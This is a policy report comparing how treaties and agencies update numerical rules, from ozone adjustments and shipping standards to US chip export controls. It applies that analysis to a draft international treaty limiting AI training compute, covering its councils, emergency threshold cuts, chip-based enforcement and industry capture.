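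The versions differ most on amendments. Under *Article XIV* on the website, a third of all parties must support considering an amendment, and any single party can then block it. If the council recommends the amendment, parties that say nothing for 90 days are counted as consenting, as with changes to the chemical weapons schedules, so a number is much easier to change than the treaty itself.

In the paper, both kinds of change depend on the same two governments. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them, and an amendment the council agrees on takes effect for everyone. Both versions call for a review conference every three years.

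The website's notes mention starting with only the United States and China as an alternative, which is close to what the paper proposes. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes the two-country council, so that seems to be the institute's current position.

### A worked example: a tenfold advance

Suppose someone discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the compute to reach a given level of ability. Every limit would then have to fall tenfold to restore the original protection. At the estimated historical rate, that much progress takes about two years, but it could happen suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold by itself.

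| Limit | In the draft | After the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of existing models above | 10²³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Monitoring of training runs above | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Largest group of chips allowed outside monitored facilities | 16 H100s | 1.6 H100s |

Someone first has to notice the advance. The technical body can test models from declared training runs to see whether the limits still work. But the paper's draft allows runs above 10²² FLOP to use only methods on an approved list, so these tests would probably miss a new one. An intelligence agency, a whistleblower or a scientist who discovered the method by accident would be more likely to report it. Meanwhile, anyone with 16 H100s could use the method for a week without approval and get a model that would previously have taken nearly 10²³ FLOP.

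The director-general can then lower the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The new limits could bind governments in a few days, whereas a Montreal Protocol adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to legal force. But as with ozone adjustments, national law would have to apply the new limits to companies. Unless it did so automatically, the 30 days could run out before developers had to change anything.

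The council has to decide by day 30 whether to keep the lower limits. In the website's version, that takes eight votes if all 15 members vote, or six if only the minimum of ten take part and none abstain. In the paper's version, the old limits return unless both the United States and China approve the lower ones. Neither emergency clause specifies whether the director-general could then issue the same order again, which would leave the council with little control.

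Under the paper's rules, a country that wants stricter limits can also refuse to approve training runs, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run above 10²² FLOP. If China vetoed the lower ban, American inspectors could still turn down every run above 10²³ FLOP, including those in China. In practice, either country could therefore tighten the ban on large runs by itself, but both would have to agree to loosen it. Refusals would not limit runs too small to need approval, and repeated refusals might destroy the agreement.

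Other countries have fewer choices. France, for example, has a permanent seat in the website's version, although it could be outvoted. In the paper's version, France has no vote at first. It could raise a formal concern, but the same two-country council would consider it. It could also withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment before leaving.

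The chip limit is the hardest to update. If it stayed at 16 H100s, an undeclared cluster could do the equivalent of a banned training run in 73 days instead of two years. Lowering it to 1.6 H100s would set it at the computing power of roughly 5 to 16 home computers, by MIRI's comparison. Scher and colleagues expect even a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, since clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They suggest the limit might have to fall to eight. The director-general could announce a much lower limit in a day, but inspectors would probably never be able to enforce it.

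### Objections and replies

#### Power in few hands

Scher and colleagues defend the two-country council by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that rules are easier to change with fewer decision-makers. They expect the council to grow as other countries with leverage negotiate for seats.

The legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014), quoted in *lit review of some international organisations*, point out that a higher voting requirement makes decisions harder to reach but protects more states from being outvoted. The paper's rule gives two countries full protection and the others none. The website's majority rule shares power more widely, but it would let other governments impose limits on the two countries with the most to lose. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting that after its campaign against the shipping levy.

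Both versions also give a lot of power to technical staff. The website's notes say that leaders may hesitate to delegate so much, but that experts may not trust politicians with difficult technical questions. The public would have little part in either version. The technical body would keep the details of its tests secret unless the director-general thought releasing them might reduce the risk of extinction, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a new limit was justified.

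#### Pressure to relax the limits

Limits this strict would cost AI companies a great deal, and the companies would press governments to raise them. Scher and colleagues reply that the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure, since neither country could loosen it alone. This is a good answer, but consensus also stops either country from permanently lowering a formal limit alone. The treaty could instead let an emergency reduction stand unless both countries voted to cancel it.

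The website's version offers less protection. A company would need two-thirds of the council to approve an exemption, but a simple majority could raise the limit for everyone. Getting the limit raised would therefore be easier than getting an exemption, even though it would weaken the treaty more.

#### Verification

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centers with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000, but are unsure about those with 1,000. To catch hidden projects, they would combine chip sales records, whistleblowers, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Countries would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.

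But the paper requires the council's consensus for each of these inspections, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. The version on the website requires only a majority. The paper partly makes up for this veto by having both countries gather their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learns. Each government could then judge the other's compliance for itself, though it might still be unable to inspect a suspicious building.

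Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They concede that an unconventional project might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

#### Withdrawal by a major power

The draft treaty lets countries respond to a superintelligence project with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. These measures could also be used against a country that had left the treaty. They are meant to discourage countries from following the example of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

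Carrying out that threat against the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, so it would probably deter smaller countries more than the two that matter most. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and they suggest stronger ones that the draft omits, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's AI chips.

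#### Acting too late

The draft mainly restricts training and leaves people free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this by noting that, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once such models existed, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Tightening a training limit does not affect models that people already have, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so an agreement negotiated now might already need controls on use.

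### Limits enforced by the chips

In *Part III* of a study for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building part of the enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would have a secure processor that could prove what the chip had been used for or block certain computations. For example, it could block a training run above a set size unless the model had passed safety checks.

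The proposal contains two kinds of adjustable rule. The first defines which chips need the secure processor and how large a cluster of ordinary chips anyone may keep. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate these thresholds continuously, tightening them if oversight fails or small clusters prove dangerous, and loosening them if the risks are manageable. They consider negotiation unavoidable because the technology can't stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without the processor.

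The second kind is the software rules on the chips. A chip would accept an update only if all participating countries, or some large fraction of them, had cryptographically signed it. No government could rewrite the rules alone, and one that wanted to leave would have to build up a new stock of chips gradually, giving others time to react. In the tenfold example, a lower training limit could reach every equipped chip as a software update, without waiting for each country to change its laws.

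However, the signatures create a new risk, because a country that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the update that would block it. It would then be the only country free to ignore the rules. Aarne and Petrie consider several refinements, including updates that expire and a basic set of rules for chips to fall back on.

Writing the rules is also hard, because a chip often can't detect whether a computation is dangerous. The same result may be harmless or harmful depending on how people use it. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues, who would like to use similar mechanisms, think making them secure enough would take two to five years, and older chips would still need inspectors or retrofitting.

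The two proposals differ on whether the limits have to fall as algorithms improve. Aarne and Petrie argue that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, who can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. If so, rules that follow the moving frontier would probably be enough, and a treaty could leave small training runs alone and even raise some thresholds. Scher and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that attack may take far fewer resources than defense for some technologies, such as biological weapons, and that attackers may gain an advantage first even where defense eventually wins. In that case, a treaty would have to keep lowering its limits whenever algorithms improve.

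### How far diplomacy has gone

No international agreement yet limits how much compute a developer can use. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened for signature its binding *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. The convention sets general duties, such as protecting privacy and providing remedies for people whose rights AI has harmed. Countries do not have to apply these duties to activities that protect their national security.

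Amending the convention is slow. Under Article 28, the organization's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, which then takes effect 30 days after every party has accepted it. One government could block a change by never replying. Requiring every party's acceptance is even stricter than the two-thirds rule that stalled shipping safety rules in the 1960s. This matters less here because the convention has no technical limits that could go out of date, but the amendment process would make it hard to add any.

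On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline is ambitious, since governments spent seven years negotiating the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants under an existing treaty. A short framework that left numerical limits to a later procedure would be more realistic, though governments would still have to agree on who controlled that procedure.

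Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two countries that would run MIRI's council.

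Those two governments have made at least one relevant commitment to each other, a 2024 agreement to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. MIRI proposes building on it in stages. They would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, then warn each other before major training runs, and only then negotiate limits on training.

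## Speed, legitimacy and capture compared across the cases

The draft AI treaty has no track record, but most of the other procedures do. The first table lists who can change a rule under each procedure, who can stop a change, and what courts can do about it.

| Procedure | Who decides | Vote or veto | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments | All parties | Two-thirds, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | A US court refused to enforce exemption decisions |
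| Shipping rules | Parties, in committee | Two-thirds to adopt; about a third of parties, or half of world tonnage, can block | None in these disputes |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Executive Council, then all parties | One objection forces a conference decision, by two-thirds if consensus fails | None in the Novichok case |
| US emergency drug bans | Drug Enforcement Administration | None, but Congress can override | Permanent orders only |
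| US appliance standards | Energy Department | None, but Congress can revoke a standard | Strong; a court blocked a rollback |
| EU delegated acts, including the AI Act threshold | Commission | Parliament or Council can object | Yes, though companies find it easier to sue than the public does |
| US chip controls | Commerce Department's export bureau | None | Very limited |
| State AI laws | Legislature | Ordinary vote | Constitutional challenges |
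| South Korea's AI decree | President and cabinet | None in the National Assembly | Courts can refuse to apply it |

The second table gives response times and the direction of change.

| Procedure | Shortest response | Longest response | Direction | Main channel of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments | About 26 months (CFC phase-out) | 15 years (first CFC limit) | Mostly tighter | Requests for exemptions |
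| Shipping rules | 34 months (port security) | About 7 years, if governments adopt the carbon price in 2027 | Tighter | Pressure between governments |
| Chemical weapons schedules | 27 months | Only one case | Tighter | Objections by governments |
| US emergency drug bans | No clear starting date | No clear starting date | Tighter | Disputes in Congress |
| US appliance standards | About 6 years (typical minimum) | More than 12 years (air conditioners) | Tighter, with attempts to loosen since 2025 | Delay and redefinition |
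| EU delegated acts | 4 years (titanium dioxide) | More than 6 years (diesel road test) | Both | Private bargaining before adoption |
| EU AI Act threshold | No change after 16 months | No change yet | Pressure to loosen | National governments |
| US chip controls | 12 months to tighten, 1 to loosen | 37 months to tighten, 26 to loosen | Both | Access to the president, trade talks |
| State AI laws and South Korea's decree | No threshold change yet | No threshold change yet | None yet | Bargaining before enactment |

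Two of the longest times need to be read with caution because the 15 years for CFCs include the time spent making the treaty itself and officials approved the diesel test under the EU's older committee procedure.

The procedure that was fastest on paper saved little time in practice. The US export bureau can issue a rule without a vote, a comment period or much risk in court, yet it took 12 to 37 months to tighten the chip controls. Governments took 26 to 34 months over the CFC phase-out, the Novichok listings and the port security code, all of which needed agreement among dozens of states.

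### Where the time goes

Response time has three parts. Someone with the power to act has to notice the problem and propose a rule, the decision-makers have to agree on it, and the rule then has to take effect. Agencies often work in private, so outsiders can't always tell when the first part ended and the second began. The table below therefore combines those two parts, with all figures in months.

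| Change | Noticing and agreeing | Taking effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of Nvidia's A800 chip | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| CFC phase-out | About 13 | 13 | About 26 |
| Novichok listings | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Port security code | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| Titanium dioxide classification | 25 | 24 | 49 |
| SEER 13 air-conditioner standard | More than 84 | 60 | More than 144 |

Most fast procedures shorten the last part of the process. Tacit acceptance replaces an open-ended wait for paperwork with a fixed date. Ozone adjustments skip ratification, so they took effect 9 to 17 months sooner than amendments adopted at the same meetings. The export bureau can cut this part to almost nothing, but companies then lose time to prepare.

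Some procedures also make agreement quicker. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines for each step, and an emergency drug order requires officials to consider three factors instead of eight. The European Parliament can only accept or reject a delegated act, which avoids months of negotiation over its wording. With a preset trigger, legislators agree years in advance, but in the light-bulb case the argument just shifted to whether the triggering event had happened.

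Hardly any of these procedures help anyone notice that a rule needs to change. The ozone treaty is the main exception, because it requires expert assessments at least every four years. In the Novichok response, more than seven months passed before any government filed a proposal. Governments and experts noticed the problem with the EU's compute threshold long ago, but the Commission has still not acted. A shorter objection period would not have helped in either case.

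The fastest international response in this report comes from outside the nine cases. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) describes a resolution that the UN Security Council adopted less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required all 191 UN members to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The port security code, a response to the same attacks, took 34 months. The council has only 15 members, already had the power to bind all the others, and could copy the resolution's main provisions from an existing treaty that only four states had ratified. The three weeks don't include the time governments then needed to write the duties into national law.

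### A survey of 691 treaties

A handful of cases can't show what is typical. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) examines 691 environmental treaties with at least three members, signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half of them, 335, contain rules for their own amendment. Many treaties have more than one procedure, often a separate one for annexes, so the paper sorts 491 procedures into four types. It counts changes to annexes as amendments.

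| Type | How it works | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Nothing changes until every party agrees | 33.8% | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Every party must agree to adopt a change, but can then stay out of it | 20.4% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | A majority can adopt a change, and objectors can stay out | 39.3% | 38 | 2.75 |
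| Hard majority | A majority can adopt a change, and objectors must accept it or leave | 6.1% | 30 | 1.40 |

Tacit acceptance in shipping is close to the soft majority type, while ozone adjustments work like a hard majority. More than half of all amendment procedures give every state a veto over adoption, and this share has not fallen over time. New treaties are much more likely than old ones to include an amendment procedure, but the procedures are no easier to use.

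Treaties with an amendment procedure had 1.42 amendments on average, compared with 0.10 for treaties without one. The difference can't all be attributed to the procedure, because governments that expect to update a treaty have more reason to include one. The count also doesn't measure how prompt, strict or important the changes were.

Only 16 procedures could bind a state to a change it had not accepted, and most of those cover minor matters. Bélanger and Morin name three treaties that would let a majority impose important changes on everyone, but governments had never amended any of them. The ozone treaty, with its repeated binding adjustments, is therefore a very unusual model.

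#### The price of letting states stay out

Soft procedures make agreement easier by letting reluctant states keep their old obligations, but the treaty's members then split into groups with different duties. Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, for example, Australia had accepted none of 20 newly added substances, India eight and China 11.

Bélanger and Morin suggest measuring the split by counting pairs of states, since a treaty is partly a set of promises between each member and every other. A treaty with *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If *k* members stay out of a change, the change applies to only (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1)/2 pairs. Six members make 15 pairs. If one state stays out, 5 pairs stay on the old terms, and if two stay out, 9 do, so a third of the members can keep most of the relationships unchanged.

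The same arithmetic applies to the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants. With 22 of 198 parties (11%) outside it, the amendment creates mutual obligations for 15,400 of the 19,503 possible pairs of parties, or 79%, and leaves the other 21% without them.

Pair counts treat all states alike, which would be misleading for AI. A limit on AI training would lose little if a hundred countries without a large AI developer stayed out, but it would fail in its purpose if the United States or China did.

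The survey also gives a reason to expect those two countries to insist on a veto. Treaties in which one member is much richer than the rest are less likely to have amendment procedures, and the procedures they have more often require unanimity. The United States and Russia are associated with hard vetoes, while China is more associated with soft majorities, though partly because it joins fewer small treaties. The two-country council in the draft AI treaty fits the American pattern of hard vetoes well.

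### Consent given in advance

Supporters of fast procedures argue that consent to a procedure carries over to its results. A government that joins the ozone treaty can read the adjustment clause first, so it knows that the limits will change and that other countries may outvote it. By joining anyway, it agrees to be bound. Supporters make a similar argument about domestic agencies. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature gives an agency a defined power, and both can later take that power away.

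Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, distinguishes general consent to the rules for making law from specific consent to a particular obligation. For instance, a state can accept a court's authority over all future disputes, or only over a dispute it already knows about. General consent is weaker because the state doesn't know what it will be asked to do.

Helfer doubts that general consent is enough and quotes the legal scholar Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". Helfer's own, more practical objection is that international law has few ways to force a state to comply. A government that dislikes a new rule can often ignore it, and the more burdensome the rule, the greater the temptation. A procedure that binds every state may therefore increase the number of states formally bound by a rule but reduce compliance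 with it.

Rapid amendment procedures also create a domestic problem. Bodansky points out that a country's executive normally decides whether to object to an amendment. A parliament that ratified the original treaty may therefore never vote on later changes.

Treaty-makers seem to share these worries. Jutta Brunnée, whom Helfer cites, found only a handful of environmental treaties besides the ozone treaty that let a conference change important annexes without giving governments an opt-out, and those required consensus. Helfer concluded in 2007 that nobody had yet tested such procedures on a subject that deeply divided governments.

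The shipping carbon price has since come close to such a test, although tacit acceptance does let states opt out. Governments had accepted the procedure for half a century, but general consent to it weakened when the United States faced a costly rule it opposed. The United States challenged both the procedure and the rule, and other governments postponed the vote.

But high stakes don't always have this effect. The CFC phase-out ended an entire product line, yet governments accepted it by consensus, helped by substitutes and by money for poorer countries. Russia first objected to the Novichok listings but then accepted them, and gave up little in practice by doing so. General consent seems to weaken instead when parties disagree about whether the rule serves the purpose they all signed up for. The EU's dispute over nuclear power, a question that legislators had knowingly delegated, fits this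 explanation.

The chip controls raise a related problem, because it is far from clear that Congress agreed to using them to obtain a share of Nvidia's revenue.

#### When states have reason to comply anyway

Helfer argues that some rules need less consent because states benefit from obeying them. In counterterrorism, one country with weak laws can endanger all the others, and each country's efforts are worth more if the rest join in. With pollution, by contrast, each country gains by letting others make the cuts.

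A duty to protect AI model weights may resemble the counterterrorism case, because a theft in one country can give anyone access to the model. A limit on training is closer to the pollution case, or worse, because a country that cheated might gain a lead over its rivals. Governments could perhaps leave security standards to a majority vote, but they would probably want a say in each change to a training limit.

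Guzman's *The Case Against Consent in International Law*, by contrast, argues against requiring consent. Shipping rules in the 1960s give that position some support, because governments blocked safety measures they didn't even oppose. Unanimous consent can also be a poor measure of what people want, since one government can hold up a change that nearly all the others support.

If formal procedures stay slow, governments may bypass them. Krisch (2013) finds that treaty law has continued to rely largely on states' consent, and that states wanting speed have turned to informal bodies with few members. Consultation and representation make up for only part of the lost consent. Some AI policy already follows this pattern, including the EU's voluntary code and the Paris Call. Excluded countries may have less influence over these arrangements than over a treaty with majority voting.

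### Detecting capture

Capture is hard to prove because a company that asks for a bad rule usually offers a public-interest reason for it. A researcher would want each draft of the rule, a record of who requested each change, and the advice of experts with no stake in the result. The strongest sign of capture is a change that can't be explained by the law's purpose, though the evidence is weaker if independent experts also wanted that change.

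By this standard, the diesel test and the methyl bromide exemptions are fairly clear examples of capture, at least in part. Raising the EU's compute threshold is not a clear example, because independent experts also support it. The licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 is suspicious, but the government also wanted revenue and a trade deal, so Nvidia's lobbying may not have been decisive.

*Law Proofing the Future* predicts that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them. It draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. It also uses Mancur Olson's explanation that a few companies each have a lot to gain from a favorable rule, while the cost is spread over so many people that hardly anyone finds it worth fighting. It also cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who notes that agencies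 lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and turn to industry for guidance.

This is a plausible account of the incentives, but it doesn't measure how often AI companies get what they ask for. More direct evidence comes from individual decisions, such as the amendments that narrowed California's SB 53 to reduce opposition and the model providers' separate workshops on the EU code. These show that companies had access and received some concessions, but not how a typical rule would have looked without the companies' involvement.

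#### Panels, agencies and legislatures as targets

Expert panels often depend on people from the industry, as the ozone panel does, and an AI panel would need people who have trained frontier models. A company can influence a panel by choosing which data to share, without asking for a particular limit. Disclosure rules help with conflicts of interest, but not with data that companies withhold.

Agencies have more power that companies might want to influence. A single official can redefine a product, delay a rule or approve a license, so a lobbyist needs to persuade only a few people. The chip controls also show that an agency's independence may not matter much if a company can go directly to the president. Public comment and court review make this kind of influence easier to detect.

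Legislatures are harder for a company to sway, because it has to win over a majority in public. But they are easy to stall, because companies that benefit from the current rule, as some might from an outdated threshold, only have to prevent a vote. Legislators also bargain away parts of a bill to pass the rest, as California's did with SB 53.

#### Lobbying at every review

Some American evidence supports the worry that easy revision invites repeated lobbying. *Dynamic Rulemaking* notes that every US president since Jimmy Carter has ordered agencies to re-examine existing rules, largely at the urging of regulated industries.

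Suppose a company has a 10% chance of weakening a rule at each review, and each result is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 41% with five reviews and 65% with ten. The same is true of a group that wants a stricter rule, so frequent reviews favor whichever side can afford to take part every time, which will usually be the companies. The damage may be temporary if later reviews can reverse a bad decision.

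Making revision difficult doesn't remove this pressure, because companies then focus on the original law. The timing of that law also matters. Skladany warned in the JOLT Digest that if legislators wait too long, a new technology may have created billionaires who are ready to capture the process. *Law Proofing the Future* raises the opposite concern, that early rules protect the companies already in the market. Both could be right, depending on the rule. A costly licensing system would probably protect incumbents, while a reporting duty that applies only above a high revenue threshold would burden them most.

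### Planned revision and stable law

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor who studies risk regulation, has long argued for planning revisions in advance. In The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), Wiener and Lori Bennear describe agencies evaluating rules repeatedly on a fixed schedule, such as every five or ten years. Agencies would adjust each rule based on how it had worked, without waiting for a crisis or a new government.

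*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) extends the case to AI and recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. It lists four ways they differ from familiar ones: regulators know little at first, the technology keeps changing, some outcomes may be extremely good or bad, and people react to the rules. Nvidia, for example, reacted by designing chips for the Chinese market, and a regulator that plans only one rule will fall behind such new products.

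The case for stable rules starts from the same uncertainty. *Law Proofing the Future* argues for leaving new technology mostly to judges. It recommends general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts because they apply to everyone, including people officials dislike.

Stable rules also make investment easier. A company that spends years on a data center or a washing machine wants to know what the law will require when the project is finished. Nvidia's losses on the H20 show what a sudden change can cost. Bodansky quotes Wiener's early warning that, in international law, rules that need voluntary agreement may be like the tortoise, slow but steady, while coercive ones are more like the hare, faster but more likely to stray.

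Planned revision partly addresses the objection about investment, because companies know when a rule might change, though not what the new rule will be. But long notice can also give buyers time to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with the A800. How much notice to give depends on whether people can use the time to do what the rule is meant to prevent.

The meaning of a law can also change while its wording stays the same. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, explains that treaties tend to "freeze" the law at the moment of adoption, but that courts can update the meaning of general terms such as "commerce" without rewriting the text. A judge could therefore interpret a duty to use "state-of-the-art" safeguards in line with current technology. A numerical threshold such as 10²⁵ has a fixed meaning, so it needs an amendment procedure more than a general duty does.

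In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Thibault Schrepel proposes a similar division, with basic principles in the main law and technical thresholds in rules that are easier to change. He scored eight recent EU digital laws on 14 measures of adaptability. About three-quarters require some collection of data on their effects, but six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society trigger a review once a set threshold was met.

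This is a useful finding about the texts, though a law could score well and still never be updated. Schrepel also wrongly states that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the AI Act's list but not remove them. Article 7 allows removal under strict conditions.

### What planned reviews have changed

The evidence that scheduled reviews change rules is thin. The Regulatory Review article notes that the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has recommended periodic review since at least 1995, but that few researchers have studied how often agencies do it or how well it works. Bennear and Wiener built a database of US reviews for ACUS to fill this gap. They found, in preliminary results, that agencies are more likely to conduct reviews when a statute specifically requires them, but this does not show whether the reviews lead to better rules.

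Many reviews seem to be formalities. American Action Forum's *Lack of Information Hinders Regulatory Review* calls one long-standing US review requirement "largely a bust", because agencies face no consequences for ignoring it and often just check a box. The group campaigns for lighter regulation, but the Energy Department's missed review deadlines support the same conclusion.

Expiry dates might give reviews more force. The US health department's *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2021) describes automatic expiry as one of the most important ways to make agencies review their rules. The department planned to let many of its own rules lapse unless officials reviewed them in time, but withdrew the plan under the next administration. Testimony published by the Mercatus Center also argues that review duties have little force without an expiry date. The two sources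 are not independent, because the witness's research informed the department's economic analysis.

The fentanyl ban, which Congress kept extending, is a reason to doubt the value of expiry dates. Expiry would also wrongly put the burden on officials to renew an AI safety rule, and if they were short of staff, the protection would lapse through neglect.

The ozone treaty's scheduled reviews have the best record among these cases. The assessments preceded six rounds of tightening between 1990 and 2007. They differed from a typical agency review in that outside experts did the work and the parties had a meeting at which they could act on it. Still, the science was alarming and substitutes were arriving, so governments might have tightened the limits on a different schedule.

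Reviewing every rule would also waste effort. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review*, a draft recommendation, warns that collecting and analyzing data is costly and that some rules are poor candidates for review because the need for them is unlikely to change. A ban on AI-made child abuse images needs less frequent review than a compute threshold.

### Limits of the comparison

This comparison covers few cases, several of them chosen because they are famous. Famous cases tend to be great successes, like the CFC phase-out, or bitter fights, like the shipping carbon price, while ordinary updates attract little attention. By 2021, according to figures in Bélanger and Morin, governments had amended the main shipping safety treaty 58 times and its codes and related instruments 115 times. The port security code is one of the few changes that people outside the industry have heard of.

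Governments also choose their procedures, and they tend to allow quick changes where they already agree. An easy subject may therefore explain part of a procedure's apparent success. The comparison between adjustments and amendments to the ozone treaty largely avoids this problem, but it covers only two meetings.

The response times depend on starting dates that could reasonably be set a year or more earlier or later. The comparison also doesn't adjust for differences between the tasks, and redesigning an air conditioner takes longer than filling in a license application. Differences of a few months between procedures therefore aren't meaningful, but the choice of dates can't explain the gap between the export bureau's 12 months and the Energy Department's 12 years.

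The AI laws provide the weakest evidence because no government has yet changed a compute threshold under any of them. The claim that a delegated act or a decree would be faster than a new statute therefore rests on cases from other fields.
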